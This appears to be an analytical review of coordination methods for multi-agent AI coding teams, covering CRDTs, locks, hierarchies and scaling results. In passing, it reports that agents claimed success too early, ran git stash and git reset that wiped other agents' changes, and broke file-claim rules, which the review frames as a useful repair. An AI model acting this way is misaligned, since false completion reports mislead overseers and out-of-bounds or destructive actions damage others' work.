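Unlike STORM, a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) never rejects an edit. Each writer edits its own copy of the text without waiting for the others, and the copies exchange edits in the background until they are all identical. Many collaborative text editors already work this way.

### How the copies reach the same text

Numbered positions are unreliable when several writers edit at once. If one agent inserts a comma at character 40 without seeing that another has just added a word at character 10, the comma lands in the wrong place. A CRDT for text avoids this by giving every character a permanent identifier, such as A7 for the seventh character that copy A inserted. An edit then refers to a neighbouring character instead of a numbered position.

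*The Art of the Fugue* (Weidner and Kleppmann, 2023) describes an algorithm called Fugue that attaches each new character to a neighbour in a tree. Reading the tree in a fixed order gives the text. When two writers insert at the same place, the character with the lower ID comes first. Deleted characters leave invisible markers, called tombstones, because another writer's new text may be attached to them. Every copy uses the same rules, so any two copies that have received the same edits contain the same text.

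Suppose the toy shop's `total` ends with the line `return subtotal`. Agent A has to subtract a discount, agent B has to add 20% tax, and both type at the end of the line at the same time:

| | Agent A's copy | Agent B's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the copies exchange edits | `return subtotal - discount` | `return subtotal * 1.2` |
| Afterwards | `return subtotal - discount * 1.2` | `return subtotal - discount * 1.2` |

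Both insertions start after the final letter of `subtotal`, and A's identities come before B's, so every copy puts the discount first. The merged line runs, but it multiplies the discount by 1.2 and leaves the price untaxed. If the shop taxes the reduced price, a customer with a subtotal of 1,000 cents and a discount of 100 cents should pay 1,080 cents, but the merged line charges 880. The opposite order would charge 1,100, so no rule for ordering the two insertions could have produced the right answer.

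Git would have reported a conflict here. A CRDT removes that warning along with the wait.

The merged text can also be gibberish. Weidner and Kleppmann found that almost all the algorithms they surveyed can mix two insertions letter by letter. For example, if one person adds "eggs" to a shopping list while another adds "bread", the merged list can contain "ebrgegasd". They proved that a variant of the Fugue algorithm keeps such passages apart as far as any algorithm can. But a merge that keeps each insertion whole can still be wrong, as with the discount and the tax in the example above.

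Khan recommends CRDTs for text that writers only add to, and notes that no merge can preserve both "schema uses PostgreSQL" and "schema uses DynamoDB". One compromise is to merge everything but flag the risky places. *Manyana*, Bram Cohen's small demonstration of version control built on a CRDT, always produces a merged file and marks edits that touch each other for review. It would flag the discount and tax edits but would probably miss the earlier timeout example, where the two edits were far apart.

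### CodeCRDT

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) tests a CRDT with agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One agent writes the outline of a small web application, with a TODO marker wherever code is missing. Up to five other agents claim the markers and fill in the code, all in one shared text. They coordinate only by watching the text change. A final agent looks for errors and scores the result.

The six applications were written in TypeScript with React, a library for building web interfaces. Pugachev ran each one 50 times in sequence and 50 times in parallel, for 600 trials in total:

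| Application | Seconds in sequence | Seconds in parallel | Change in time | Change in code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45.5 | 35.9 | −21.1% | −11% |
| Markdown editor | 69.3 | 64.3 | −7.2% | −12% |
| Registration form | 56.1 | 52.2 | −7.1% | +10% |
| Dashboard | 64.4 | 83.2 | +29.1% | +98% |
| Pomodoro timer | 56.3 | 76.5 | +35.9% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualizer | 66.4 | 92.6 | +39.4% | +189% |

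Overall, parallel work was 13.1% slower. Pugachev attributes the slowdowns to the extra code, since parallel runs took less time per character on five of the six applications. That measure favors parallel runs, because several agents writing at once will produce characters faster. A user gains little from a dashboard that arrives later with twice as much code. Even on the visualizer, where the gain per character was largest, the parallel agents produced text only about twice as fast.

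The times fit a simpler explanation, that parallel work is faster when the parts are independent. Pugachev classed the three applications that got faster as loosely connected and the three that got slower as tightly connected. But he based these classes on the finished code, and the paper later describes the Markdown editor as highly coupled.

The copies matched in every run. The rate of semantic conflicts, such as duplicate declarations and mismatched types, is much less certain. Pugachev inspected 60 of the 600 runs by hand and estimated a rate of 5–10%, or three to six of the 60. The same passage gives figures of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. These can't be conflict rates if the overall rate is below 10%, but they could be each group's share of the conflicts. Pugachev doesn't report how many of the 60 runs were parallel. If half were sequential, the rate among parallel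 runs could be about twice as high.

Type errors were far more common than that, but concurrent editing doesn't seem to have caused most of them. The parallel code averaged dozens of TypeScript errors on five of the six applications, but the sequential code had even more on four of those five.

Because the sequential runs used the same shared text, the experiment can't show whether a CRDT works better than worktrees or locks.

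### AgentRoom

Cho and Lee's AgentRoom, the system used in the ledger experiment described earlier, adds explicit coordination to a CRDT workspace. All the agents write to one folder, and a CRDT merges simultaneous changes to a file within two seconds. The software also checks that brackets balance, a test that the faulty tax line would pass. Agents can claim a file, broadcast a note and look up which agent holds each file. An agent can't claim a file that another agent holds, but it can still write to that file.

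Claims matter most when there are few files. If N agents each pick one of K files at random, the chance that at least two pick the same one is:

P = 1 − (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

If each agent picks one of five files at random to edit, the chance that at least two pick the same file is 20% with two agents and 81% with four. Real agents may collide more often, because agents working on the same task tend to edit the same files.

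The agents had ten minutes to write the ledger, which had to span at least 15 files. Cho and Lee also report grades for Claude Haiku 4.5 and for pairs working in separate folders. In a later check on the Sonnet runs, software started each finished program and tried ten basic functions, such as creating an account.

| | Grade, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Grade, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Functions that worked, Sonnet |
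|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents in separate folders | 0.456 | 0.383 | 1.00 |
| One agent | 0.544 | 0.530 | 3.67 |
| Two agents, shared CRDT workspace | 0.575 | 0.657 | 4.91 |
| The same, with instructions to collaborate | 0.588 | 0.579 | 4.70 |
| The same, with instructions and coordination tools | 0.669 | 0.662 | 5.06 |

Cho and Lee conclude that the CRDT alone helps little and that the coordination tools provide most of the gain. The Sonnet grades fit this conclusion. On their earlier project page, they attributed 86% of the gain over the bare shared workspace to the tools. They dropped that figure from the paper, where they claim only that the set-ups rank in this order.

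Even the ranking is doubtful, because the shared workspace alone scored almost as well as the full system both with Haiku and when software ran the Sonnet programs. In each case, it achieved about nine-tenths of the full system's improvement over one agent.

The CRDT may have contributed little to that result. When pairs of agents using the full system wrote ten Python projects, it recorded only one merge. The agents may have benefited mainly from seeing each other's files, but Cho and Lee didn't test this with an ordinary shared folder.

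In the first row's set-up, software combined the two agents' folders after they had finished and kept the later version of any file that both had written, so the design caused lost updates. The gap between this set-up and the full system is statistically significant (p = 0.003), but the poor results aren't evidence against branches that Git merges properly.

Strict respect for claims didn't predict better code. Across 65 runs, the average grade was 0.58 when the agents had claimed every file they changed and 0.67 when they had changed at least one unclaimed file. A strict lock would also have prevented a useful repair in one three-agent run, where an agent broke the rules to fix a faulty URL pattern in a teammate's file and unblocked all the tests.

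AgentRoom's clearest benefit was that pairs of agents rarely gave up. Across four tasks and three models, single agents stopped after writing little more than a stub in 40 of 131 runs, compared with 5 of 94 for pairs. Much of this difference could come just from having a second agent. If each agent gives up 31% of the time, independently of the other, both will give up in about 10% of runs.

Cho and Lee also tried the ledger in Rust, where pairs averaged 0.740 over four runs and single agents 0.714 over five. They left out a fifth run by a pair, which scored 0.580, because its agents had defined the same four data types in two files with slightly different contents. Coordination should prevent this kind of failure, and including the run would lower the pairs' average to 0.708, just below the single agents'.

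### People and agents in one document

Agents tend to rewrite whole passages, which causes problems when a person is typing in the same document. The software maker Sim first had its agent replace the entire document each time the model produced more text, which erased whatever people had just typed. A CRDT can't prevent this if the software presents each rewrite as deleting everything and then inserting new text.

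Sim solved this by giving the agent a private copy of the document. The software compares each new version of the agent's text with that copy, works out the smallest change and sends only that change to the shared document. If it compared the text with the live document instead, a person's new sentence would look like a mistake for the agent to remove.

Sim also tested what happens when the agent deletes a paragraph that someone is editing. The CRDT kept the person's new words and attached them to whatever text remained nearby, although the engineers had expected the edit to disappear. The words can lose their meaning in the new location. If a person adds "except on Sundays" to a sentence about opening hours while the agent is deleting that sentence, the phrase may end up attached to a sentence about refunds.

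Two rewrites of one paragraph can also leave the document making the same point twice, because each agent deletes the old paragraph and inserts its own version, and a CRDT keeps both insertions. *Proof Editor Technical Issues Report* (Makelky, 2026) describes duplicated content after several agents had edited documents in an editor called Proof. This is one user's account, and it doesn't establish that such a merge was the cause.

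Developers disagree about how much a CRDT solves. In *AI agents as CRDT peers*, Willis (2026) describes a demonstration editor in which an agent has its own cursor, finds its place by searching for text and makes small edits as a person would. Willis writes that conflicts then "resolve naturally". In *CRDTs Are Not Enough When Your Coworker Is an AI Agent*, Mani reports that agents treated as ordinary participants repeatedly overwrote sections people were working on. Agents lack the cue to stay away that people get from seeing a colleague's cursor.

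Both posts come from companies describing their own products, and neither gives measurements. But Mani's objection holds even if Willis's editor works perfectly, because small edits with stable positions can still be based on stale reads. Mani's editor checks the document's version, reserves one section for the agent for a limited time, and asks for approval if a person is active there. This adds some delay, and people can't type in the reserved section unless they remove the agent.

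### What can stand in for tests

A document has no test suite, so a team needs another way to find errors in a merged text. Some documents have enough structure for software to check. For *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) built such checks for 52 kinds of document, from accounting ledgers to music notation. For a recipe, their software extracts the ingredients, quantities and steps, then scores how well they match those in the original. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score sharply, but rewriting it as 0.2 kilograms does not.

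Laban and colleagues tested models with edits that can be undone, which avoided the need to write correct answers by hand. A model might split a ledger into one file per type of expense and then, in a separate session, merge the files back in date order. Any difference from the original is an error. After 20 such edits, three of the best models of early 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. Each model worked alone, so none of this damage came from interference. Later models may do better, but a CRDT would copy any such errors to every agent's copy.

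Undoing an edit can help evaluate a model, but it can't check ordinary work because nobody can reverse an instruction to make a paragraph clearer. Comparing extracted facts is easier to reuse. Before accepting an agent's rewrite of a contract, software could list every name, date and amount that changed, and confirm that the target of each cross-reference still exists. The software should check the merged text so that it can catch semantic conflicts too.

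Asking a language model to compare the versions is simpler but less reliable. Laban and colleagues found that general measures of similarity, including a GPT-5.4 judge, explained at most 25% of the variation in the scores from their specialised checks. A narrower question, such as whether any two sentences give different delivery dates, might work better, though they didn't test this.

A person still has to check arguments, tone and emphasis. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2025, for CHI 2026) describes an editor that uses a CRDT to combine people's typing. Its agents can only suggest text in comments, and a person decides whether to insert it. Thirty people in 14 teams used the editor for a week, with agents running on GPT-4o-mini.

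People mostly accepted suggestions they had asked for. They accepted 136 suggestions made in reply to someone's comment, but only 16 that agents made while working through the whole document, although agents added 376 comments of that kind. Some participants ignored comments because there were too many. Most participants preferred to start agents by hand, and one said, "You're always afraid that some changes will happen to your documents."

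Approval also took time, averaging about an hour when one person requested a suggestion and another accepted it, compared with two minutes when the same person did both. The surrounding text may have changed in that hour, so the approver needs to read the suggestion against the current version. Lehmann and colleagues didn't compare their editor with one in which agents write directly, and they didn't count errors in the finished texts, so the study shows what people were comfortable with but not how many mistakes they caught.

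## Locks, task claims and hierarchy in large teams

A CRDT can combine edits from any number of agents, but it can't stop them from doing the same job twice. A large team needs a way to decide who does what before the work starts. Agents can lock the files or tasks they are working on, or the team can use a hierarchy in which some agents only plan and others only carry out tasks. The best-known accounts of teams with dozens or hundreds of agents come from Cursor and Anthropic, which both sell coding agents.

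### Claiming a task

An agent must check that a lock is free and take it in one atomic step. Otherwise, agents A and B can both see that `format_price` is free before either takes it, and both start writing it. On a single machine, the command `mkdir` is enough, because it creates a folder or fails if the folder already exists. UT Austin's teaching slides, *Parallel subagents*, use it to give each task to only one agent.

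Agents on different machines can use Git to claim tasks. An agent commits a small file named after the task and pushes it to the shared repository. Git normally accepts a push only if it builds on the latest version there, so when two agents claim the same task at once, the second push fails. That agent then pulls, finds the other claim and picks another task. The file should contain the agent's name, because Git would merge two identical files without reporting a conflict.

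A lock must also end if its holder crashes, so grite, Sarkar's coordination tool, uses locks that expire, called leases. A crashed agent blocks everyone else if its lease is too long, but with too short a lease, A's claim on `prices.py` can run out while A is still reasoning, and B can take the file before A writes to it. Nikolaev's Claim Plane includes fencing tokens, a standard protection against this. Usually, each new lease gets a higher number, and the storage rejects any write that carries an older number.

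Agents can ignore grite's leases, which are advisory, and can wait a long time to get one. In a deliberately crowded run with simulated agents, Sarkar counted 128 cases of lock starvation, where an agent was repeatedly refused a lock. The count was 12 when agents could also see which tasks were finished.

An agent has to claim work before starting it for the claim to prevent conflicts. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compared warnings about overlapping edits with a planner that never scheduled such edits at the same time. When n scripted agents rewrote one file together, the warnings came too late and there were n − 1 conflicts, as many as with no coordination. With the planner, there were no conflicts with up to 32 agents. That was almost guaranteed, since agents that take turns can't collide, but it means the team gives up parallel work on that file.

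Claims don't make the agents better programmers either. Nikolaev's strictest policy raised the success rate from 6.7% to 60.0% on the CooperBench pairs with known conflicts, but left it at 40.0% on the other pairs.

### Twenty agents and one locked file

Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, started building a web browser called FastRender with coding agents in late 2025. A single agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 lost track of the work and kept announcing success too early. Cursor later tried a team of equal agents that coordinated through a shared file protected by a lock. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status.

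Wilson Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) that the agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Some crashed while holding it, tried to take it when they already had it, or wrote to the file without it. More prompting didn't help.

Even when the lock worked, agents spent most of their time waiting for it. Twenty agents did the work of two or three, or of one to three according to Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, the follow-up a month later. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent takes c minutes over each task and holds the lock for h of them. Only one agent can hold it at a time, so however large the team is:

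speed-up over one agent ≤ c / h

A limit of two or three means that each agent held the lock for a third to a half of its working time, which is a very long time to update one line in a file. An agent that takes the lock, edits the file and releases the lock in three separate iterations keeps the other agents waiting while it reasons between them.

Much of this waiting was avoidable, because ordinary software could have taken the lock, recorded the claim and released the lock in a single tool call. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a similar system, in which agents pick tasks from a shared list, the software locks the file while it records a claim, and a task stays unavailable until the tasks it depends on are complete. Cursor's experience is therefore good evidence against asking models to operate locks themselves, but weaker evidence against locks in general.

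A well-run task list doesn't guarantee good work, however. Yang, Nie and colleagues tested Claude Code's agent teams alongside Co-Coder. On the harder projects, the teams were the fastest and cheapest option but passed only 16.3% of tests, compared with 20.1% for a single agent. Anthropic still labels the feature experimental and recommends a single session or ordinary sub-agents for edits to the same file or work with many dependencies.

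Cursor next replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for a hard problem from beginning to end, and the project went for long periods without progress. Lin blames the lack of hierarchy. That is plausible, since a small change is less likely to conflict with another agent's, but Cursor didn't publish a test that separates the effect of lacking a hierarchy from the effects of the prompt or the model.

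### From equal agents to recursive planners

Cursor went through several designs before it settled on one:

| Design | Who chose the tasks | Why Cursor changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal agents with a locked file | Each agent | Long waits and misused locks |
| Equal agents with optimistic control | Each agent | Agents avoided hard tasks |
| Planner, executor, workers and judge | The planner set the plan in advance, and the executor created tasks from it | Each round waited for the slowest worker, and the plan couldn't adapt |
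| Continuous executor with workers | The executor, as it went along | The executor had too many jobs |
| Recursive planners with workers | Each planner, for its own part | Cursor kept this design for the browser |

In the third design, the executor was the lead agent responsible for completing the plan. A separate judge decided after each round whether to run another. This design solved many of the coordination problems, but some agents went in unproductive directions and nobody could redirect them until the next round.

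Cursor dropped the judge and gave the planning to the continuous executor. The executor now also had to explore the code, create tasks, check on workers, review and merge their changes, and decide when the project was finished. It sometimes slept for no reason, did the work itself or claimed too early that the project was finished.

The final design gives each agent a much narrower job. A root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. When part of the project is large enough, the planner creates a subplanner that takes full responsibility for it, and the subplanner can create subplanners of its own. Workers pick up the resulting tasks. Each worker edits its own copy of the repository and does not communicate with the others.

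When a worker finishes, it writes a handoff to the planner that requested the task, describing what it did, where it departed from the instructions and any concerns. In the toy shop, a worker might report that `orders.py` is done but that `total` crashes on an empty cart. The planner can then create a task to fix `total`, so the worker doesn't have to go beyond its own assignment.

Reporting upwards also saves a lot of communication. A group of 300 equal agents has 44,850 possible pairs, while a tree of 300 agents has only 299 links. But a worker hears about a decision elsewhere in the tree only if a planner passes it on or the worker finds it in the code.

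Cursor tried these designs one after another on a changing project, while revising its prompts and moving to newer models, and gave no scores for them. The sequence is a useful list of things that can go wrong, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from the hierarchy.

### Why Cursor removed the integrator

The browser team originally had an integrator agent that checked everyone's work and merged it. The integrator was meant to maintain quality across the project and keep workers from all pushing and resolving conflicts at once, but with hundreds of workers it became a bottleneck. At the team's peak of about 1,000 commits an hour, a single integrator would have had 3.6 seconds per commit.

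In January, Lin wrote that workers could already handle conflicts themselves. But in July, Lin wrote in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that workers were bad at resolving conflicts and tended either to overwrite the other change or to abandon their own. Cursor now gives each conflict to an agent that worked on neither change. Unlike the old integrator, this agent steps in only when changes conflict, so most work doesn't have to wait for it.

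### Letting some errors through

Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be completely correct. Under that rule, one small mistake on the main branch, such as a typo or a changed function name, could stop hundreds of agents from committing until somebody fixed it. Many workers left their own tasks to fix the same error and interfered with each other's changes.

CAID gives its engineers a similar incentive by making them fix every failure they encounter. If `parse_price` breaks, two or three engineers on a team of four might each write a repair, and hundreds could do so on a team of 300.

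Under the relaxed rule, an agent can leave an unrelated error alone and trust that someone else will fix it soon. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and steady. However, a steady error rate doesn't mean that the program usually works. If commits introduce r errors an hour and each lasts d hours on average, the average number of errors present at any moment is:

N = r × d

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of 1,000 commits an hour break something and each error lasts six minutes. Then there are 20 new errors an hour (r), each lasting 0.1 hours (d), and an average of 2 errors present at once (N). If the errors arrive independently, the main branch is free of errors only about 14% of the time (e^(−2)). The number of errors isn't growing, but anyone who downloads the code at a random moment will probably get a broken version.

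For this reason, Lin recommends a separate "green" branch, where an agent regularly takes a snapshot of the project and repairs it before release. The approach is reasonable for a browser under construction, but it would work poorly for the live cluster that Lyu and colleagues used, where a temporary error can immediately affect users.

### What the browser showed

The browser run lasted about a week and made 10 million tool calls. Lin told Simon Willison, a programmer and writer, that roughly 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, with about 300 on each large machine. Willison (2026) reports in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* that the repository had nearly 30,000 commits. Even if all of them came from that week, the average would be under 180 an hour, far below the peak of 1,000.

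Cursor initially published little evidence that the browser worked. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the pseudonymous developer embedding-shapes (2026) found no version that compiled cleanly among the latest 100 commits. This is consistent with a team that tolerates errors but has no green branch. However, 100 commits take only six minutes at the peak rate, so the browser may have compiled earlier. Within days, Cursor had added build instructions, and Willison followed them and got a working browser window. With JavaScript turned off, Wikipedia and CNN were slow but usable.

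The code was poor. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of the systems the company assesses, and 2.1 for architecture because its parts were tightly coupled. The company sells the tool that produced these scores, but Lin acknowledges that the browser fell far short of polished software.

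The two early reports don't count merge conflicts, duplicated work or failed tasks, and they don't give costs or compare the team with a single agent on the same budget. Lin describes the scaling as linear, but that refers to the number of tokens the agents produced, which would also rise if they spent their time undoing each other's changes.

### The same team design on SQLite

The July report suggests that this can happen. Cursor asked its old and new systems to rebuild the database SQLite in Rust from its 835-page manual, with the same models and time limit. A hidden test suite graded the results. After four hours, the new system scored between 73% and 85%, depending on the models, and the old one between 11% and 77%.

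With Grok 4.5, the old system produced 68,000 commits and more than 70,000 merge conflicts in about two hours, and Cursor paused it. In one file, 1,173 agents caused 7,771 conflicts. The old system's hierarchy alone had not prevented these conflicts. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours, with no more than 47 in any file. Cursor had earlier reported "minimal conflicts" among hundreds of workers building a browser, but the same general approach produced far more conflicts on this task with a different model.

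Much of the improvement came from making fewer commits. The old run committed about 70 times as fast, so the new one would have made roughly 1,000 commits in two hours, or 2,000 in four if the pace held. That implies at most one conflict for every two commits, down from about one per commit. The published totals therefore show that conflicts per commit fell by roughly half or more, not seventyfold.

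Several changes addressed the causes of the conflicts. In the old run, planners that didn't know about each other duplicated each other's work, and the project ended up with three separate SQL packages. Planners must now make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two parts of the tree decide the same question. They record decisions in shared documents, and code that relies on a decision includes a compiler-checked link to its document. When a file attracts too many edits, workers flag it, the system blocks new commits to it, and another agent splits it up.

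The new system also lets an agent deliberately make breaking changes to core code outside its assignment and leave a comment explaining why. When other agents' code then fails to compile, they look for the cause and find the comment. In the toy shop, an agent that renamed `parse_price` to `parse_cents` would break `cart.py`, and the next agent to work on that file would find the reason beside the new function. This works when a name or type changes, but not when a function switches from cents to dollars and the code still compiles.

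This is Cursor's closest published work to a controlled comparison, but it tests all the changes together, apparently with one run of each kind. Lin also left out GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell into runaway spirals under the existing prompts, so the results cover only models that suited the system. Cursor also has a commercial interest, because one of the cheaper models it promotes is its own. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, SpaceX has bought the company behind Cursor for $60 billion.

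### A C compiler without a manager

Anthropic had some success without a hierarchy. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a C compiler in Rust with no manager and no way to message each other.

Each agent ran in its own container with its own clone of the repository. To claim a task, it added a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a folder called `current_tasks`. If two agents claimed the same task, Git's synchronization forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it pulled and merged the others' changes, pushed its own and deleted the claim. A loop then started a new session in a fresh container. Carlini writes that merge conflicts were frequent but that Claude could resolve them. He does not report how many conflicts occurred or how many were resolved badly.

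The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler can build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It can't fully replace GCC, the standard free compiler. It relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 machines, its assembler and linker were still buggy, and the programs it produces run more slowly than GCC's do even when all of GCC's optimizations are turned off. Near the end, new features often broke existing ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic tests.

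Equal agents succeeded here but failed at Cursor. One difference is that each of Carlini's tasks had its own claim file, so agents competed only when they wanted the same task, while Cursor's agents all queued for one lock. The tests were probably the bigger difference. There were hundreds of separate failing tests, so each agent could pick a different one and tell for itself when it had finished. The tests also recorded which work was complete, and Sarkar found that locks need such a record. Carlini's team was also smaller than Cursor's later ones and used a newer Claude model, so the two reports don't show whether a hierarchy is necessary.

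Agents still wrote some code more than once, so Carlini assigned one agent to combine the duplicates. He gave others jobs such as writing documentation and improving speed. A person therefore did some of the task division that Cursor leaves to planners. Carlini did not compare this setup with a single agent or a managed team.

### Sixteen agents and one kernel bug

The compiler project's main coordination failure came when the agents started on the Linux kernel. Unlike a test suite, which contains many small programs, the kernel is one enormous program that works only if the compiler handles nearly every file correctly. Every agent tried to build it, hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents made no more progress than one.

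The claim files didn't prevent this. Two agents can claim tasks with different names and still end up working on the same bug. Separate clones didn't help either, because each clone contained the same broken compiler.

Carlini solved the problem by using GCC as a reference. A new test program compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had built. If it failed, the test program recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause. Each agent started with a different set of files, so they found different bugs.

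A rough calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose Claude's compiler mishandles 100 files, each for its own reason, and each of 16 agents tracks down one of them at random. They would find about 15 different bugs between them:

100 × (1 − 0.99¹⁶) ≈ 15

When every agent built the whole kernel, they all found one.

Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together. Random subsets rarely include both files. If Claude's compiler gets a tenth of the files, it gets a given file 10% of the time but a given pair only about 1% of the time. To find such pairs, Carlini had to add delta debugging, a method that repeatedly shrinks a failing set.

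### Making work separable

Carlini's change used GCC to let the same agents, with the same kernel, test one part while assuming that the rest worked. A stub serves a similar purpose for a missing function, but a reference implementation is more useful because it behaves correctly. In the toy shop, a trusted copy of `prices.py` would let one engineer test `cart.py` while another repaired the real `parse_price`.

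Carlini used a simpler version of the same idea to save time on the ordinary tests, adding a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could tell whether it had broken something, but different agents got different samples.

A team at Bun, which makes a tool for running JavaScript and belongs to Anthropic, later divided an even larger job among agents. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust. The first attempt failed in about two minutes. One agent ran `git stash`, which sets aside all the uncommitted changes in a folder, including other agents' changes. Another ran `git stash pop`, which restores them. A `git reset`, which discards them, followed.

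The repository was too big to give every agent a worktree, so Sumner banned those commands and used four worktrees with 16 agents in each. When the translated code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, the software saved them to a list, grouped by package and file, and divided them among the agents. The agents couldn't rerun the compiler while they worked. This kept them from all reacting to each other's half-finished edits, as Cursor's agents had done, but some of the errors would have been out of date by the time an agent reached them.

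For that stage, the 64 agents formed 16 groups, each with one agent to fix errors, two to review the fixes and one to apply the corrections. The work peaked at 695 commits an hour. After 11 days, the new version passed Bun's test suite on all six platforms. The Decoder reported a cost of about $165,000. Sumner oversaw the process for most of that time and repeatedly changed the instructions.

Outside these companies, *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes another C compiler that concurrent agents built from an almost empty repository. After 123 hours, the compiler had about 249,000 lines and passed all 220 cases in one test suite. The amount of text a team produces is a poor measure of its work, since at one point an agent accidentally committed 74,107 lines of the compiler's own output.

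All of these projects rebuilt something whose correct behaviour was already known. Browsers have published standards, SQLite has a long manual, a C compiler can be checked against test suites and GCC, and each Zig file in Bun was a guide for writing its Rust replacement. A team building a new product often has none of these, and a planner may have to divide the work before anyone knows how the parts should behave.

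## Execution instability as teams grow

The same team design can do well or badly on the same task, depending on how its manager happens to divide the work. Geng and Neubig show this with two CAID runs on minitorch, a small teaching version of the machine-learning toolkit PyTorch. One run passed 8.7% of the tests and the other passed 34.3%, compared with 17.4% for a single agent.

### One file that nobody wrote

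Geng and Neubig trace the difference to `autodiff.py`, which calculates the gradients needed for training. In the better run, the manager assigned this file to an engineer who kept working on it, and the files that depend on it then progressed too. In the worse run, the manager never assigned it to anyone, though several engineers were working on other files. The single agent started the file but didn't finish it.

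The five-file shop shows why one omission can matter so much. A plan that leaves out `prices.py` and a plan that leaves out `invoice.py` both cover four of the five files. But without `prices.py`, `cart.py`, `invoice.py` and `orders.py` all fail and only `stock.py` works, while without `invoice.py` the other four files still work.

CAID's prompt tells the manager to start with the highest-priority files but adds that engineers are usually more comfortable starting with simpler tasks. That remark may sometimes lead a manager to put off a difficult file that everything else depends on. Each run had only two implementation rounds, so a file the manager skipped early might never be implemented.

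The main results list 34.4% for minitorch, so they appear to include the better run. With the worse run, the team's average gain over a single agent across the 16 libraries would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.0.

### Eight engineers on simpy

Adding engineers can also change how a manager divides the work. On simpy, a library for simulating processes such as queues, a team of four engineers with separate files passed 92.1% of the tests. With eight engineers, the manager gave several of them different functions in `events.py`, and the team passed 44.3%, compared with 77.9% for a single agent.

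Geng and Neubig attribute the instability more to the shared file than to the number of engineers. But the two causes are hard to separate, because a manager with more engineers than substantial files must either split a file between engineers or leave someone idle. CAID's manager is prompted to "maximize the utilization of the engineers", which favours splitting.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one run per team size. The minitorch runs used the same number of engineers and still differed by 26 points, so chance could explain part of the 48-point drop on simpy.

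### Why more agents add risk

A team of k agents has k(k−1)/2 pairs, and any pair can make incompatible choices. Suppose each pair's work fits together with probability p, independently of every other pair. The chance that all the work fits is then:

P(all fit) = p^(k(k−1)/2)

With p = 0.95, it falls quickly:

| Agents | Pairs | Chance that everything fits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.74 |
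| 8 | 28 | 0.24 |

The 0.95 is invented and the model is only an illustration, but it shows how much more careful a larger team has to be. For eight agents to match the 0.74 of four, each pair would have to fit with a probability of about 0.989 rather than 0.95.

Good delegation violates the model's assumption that every pair of engineers matters equally. If eight engineers work on a chain of files in which each file depends only on the one before, only seven pairs are connected, and the chance that everything fits is 0.70. Giving closely connected files to one engineer reduces the number of connected pairs further, while splitting `events.py` among several engineers creates unnecessary ones.

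The assumption that failures are independent is also unrealistic. If one engineer misunderstands whether prices are in cents, their work may clash with everyone else's at once. Failures that cluster like this happen less often than the model predicts, but each does more damage. Engineers can also repair a mismatch once a test reveals it.

With two rounds of work, eight engineers can take on more assignments than four, so the manager is less likely to leave out a file like `autodiff.py`. Whether growth helps therefore depends on whether the team was losing more from missing work or from work that didn't fit together.

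### CAID peaked at four engineers and STORM did not

Geng and Neubig found that CAID's average score on Commit0-Lite rose when the team grew from two engineers to four, then fell with eight. The drop on the simpy library alone lowered the eight-engineer average by three points. On the PaperBench papers, using more than two engineers hardly raised the score, while cost and running time kept increasing.

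In contrast, Liu and colleagues found that STORM kept improving up to eight engineers with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Engineers allowed | Engineers used, on average | Macro pass rate | Weighted pass rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 71.3 | 38.2 | $199 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 83.3 | 46.4 | $292 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 87.1 | 69.7 | $429 |

The four-engineer scores are derived from the gains Liu and colleagues report and are slightly higher than those in their main results. The total running time for the 16 libraries stayed at about 13 hours, so adding engineers raised the scores without making the work faster.

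Liu and colleagues say that extra engineers brought proportional value, because the cost per point of the weighted rate stayed fairly steady. But each additional point of the macro rate cost about $8 when going from two engineers to four, and about $36 when going from four to eight. The two measures differ because of large libraries. Babel and jinja dominate the weighted rate, and gains on them equal 92% of the macro improvement between four and eight engineers.

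Liu and colleagues attribute STORM's continued improvement, which CAID didn't match, to the check at each write, which replaces one difficult merge at the end with many small corrections. Scope overlap also rose with team size in STORM, but STORM's average didn't fall, which fits their explanation. However, they didn't run a worktree team with eight engineers, so they have no direct comparison.

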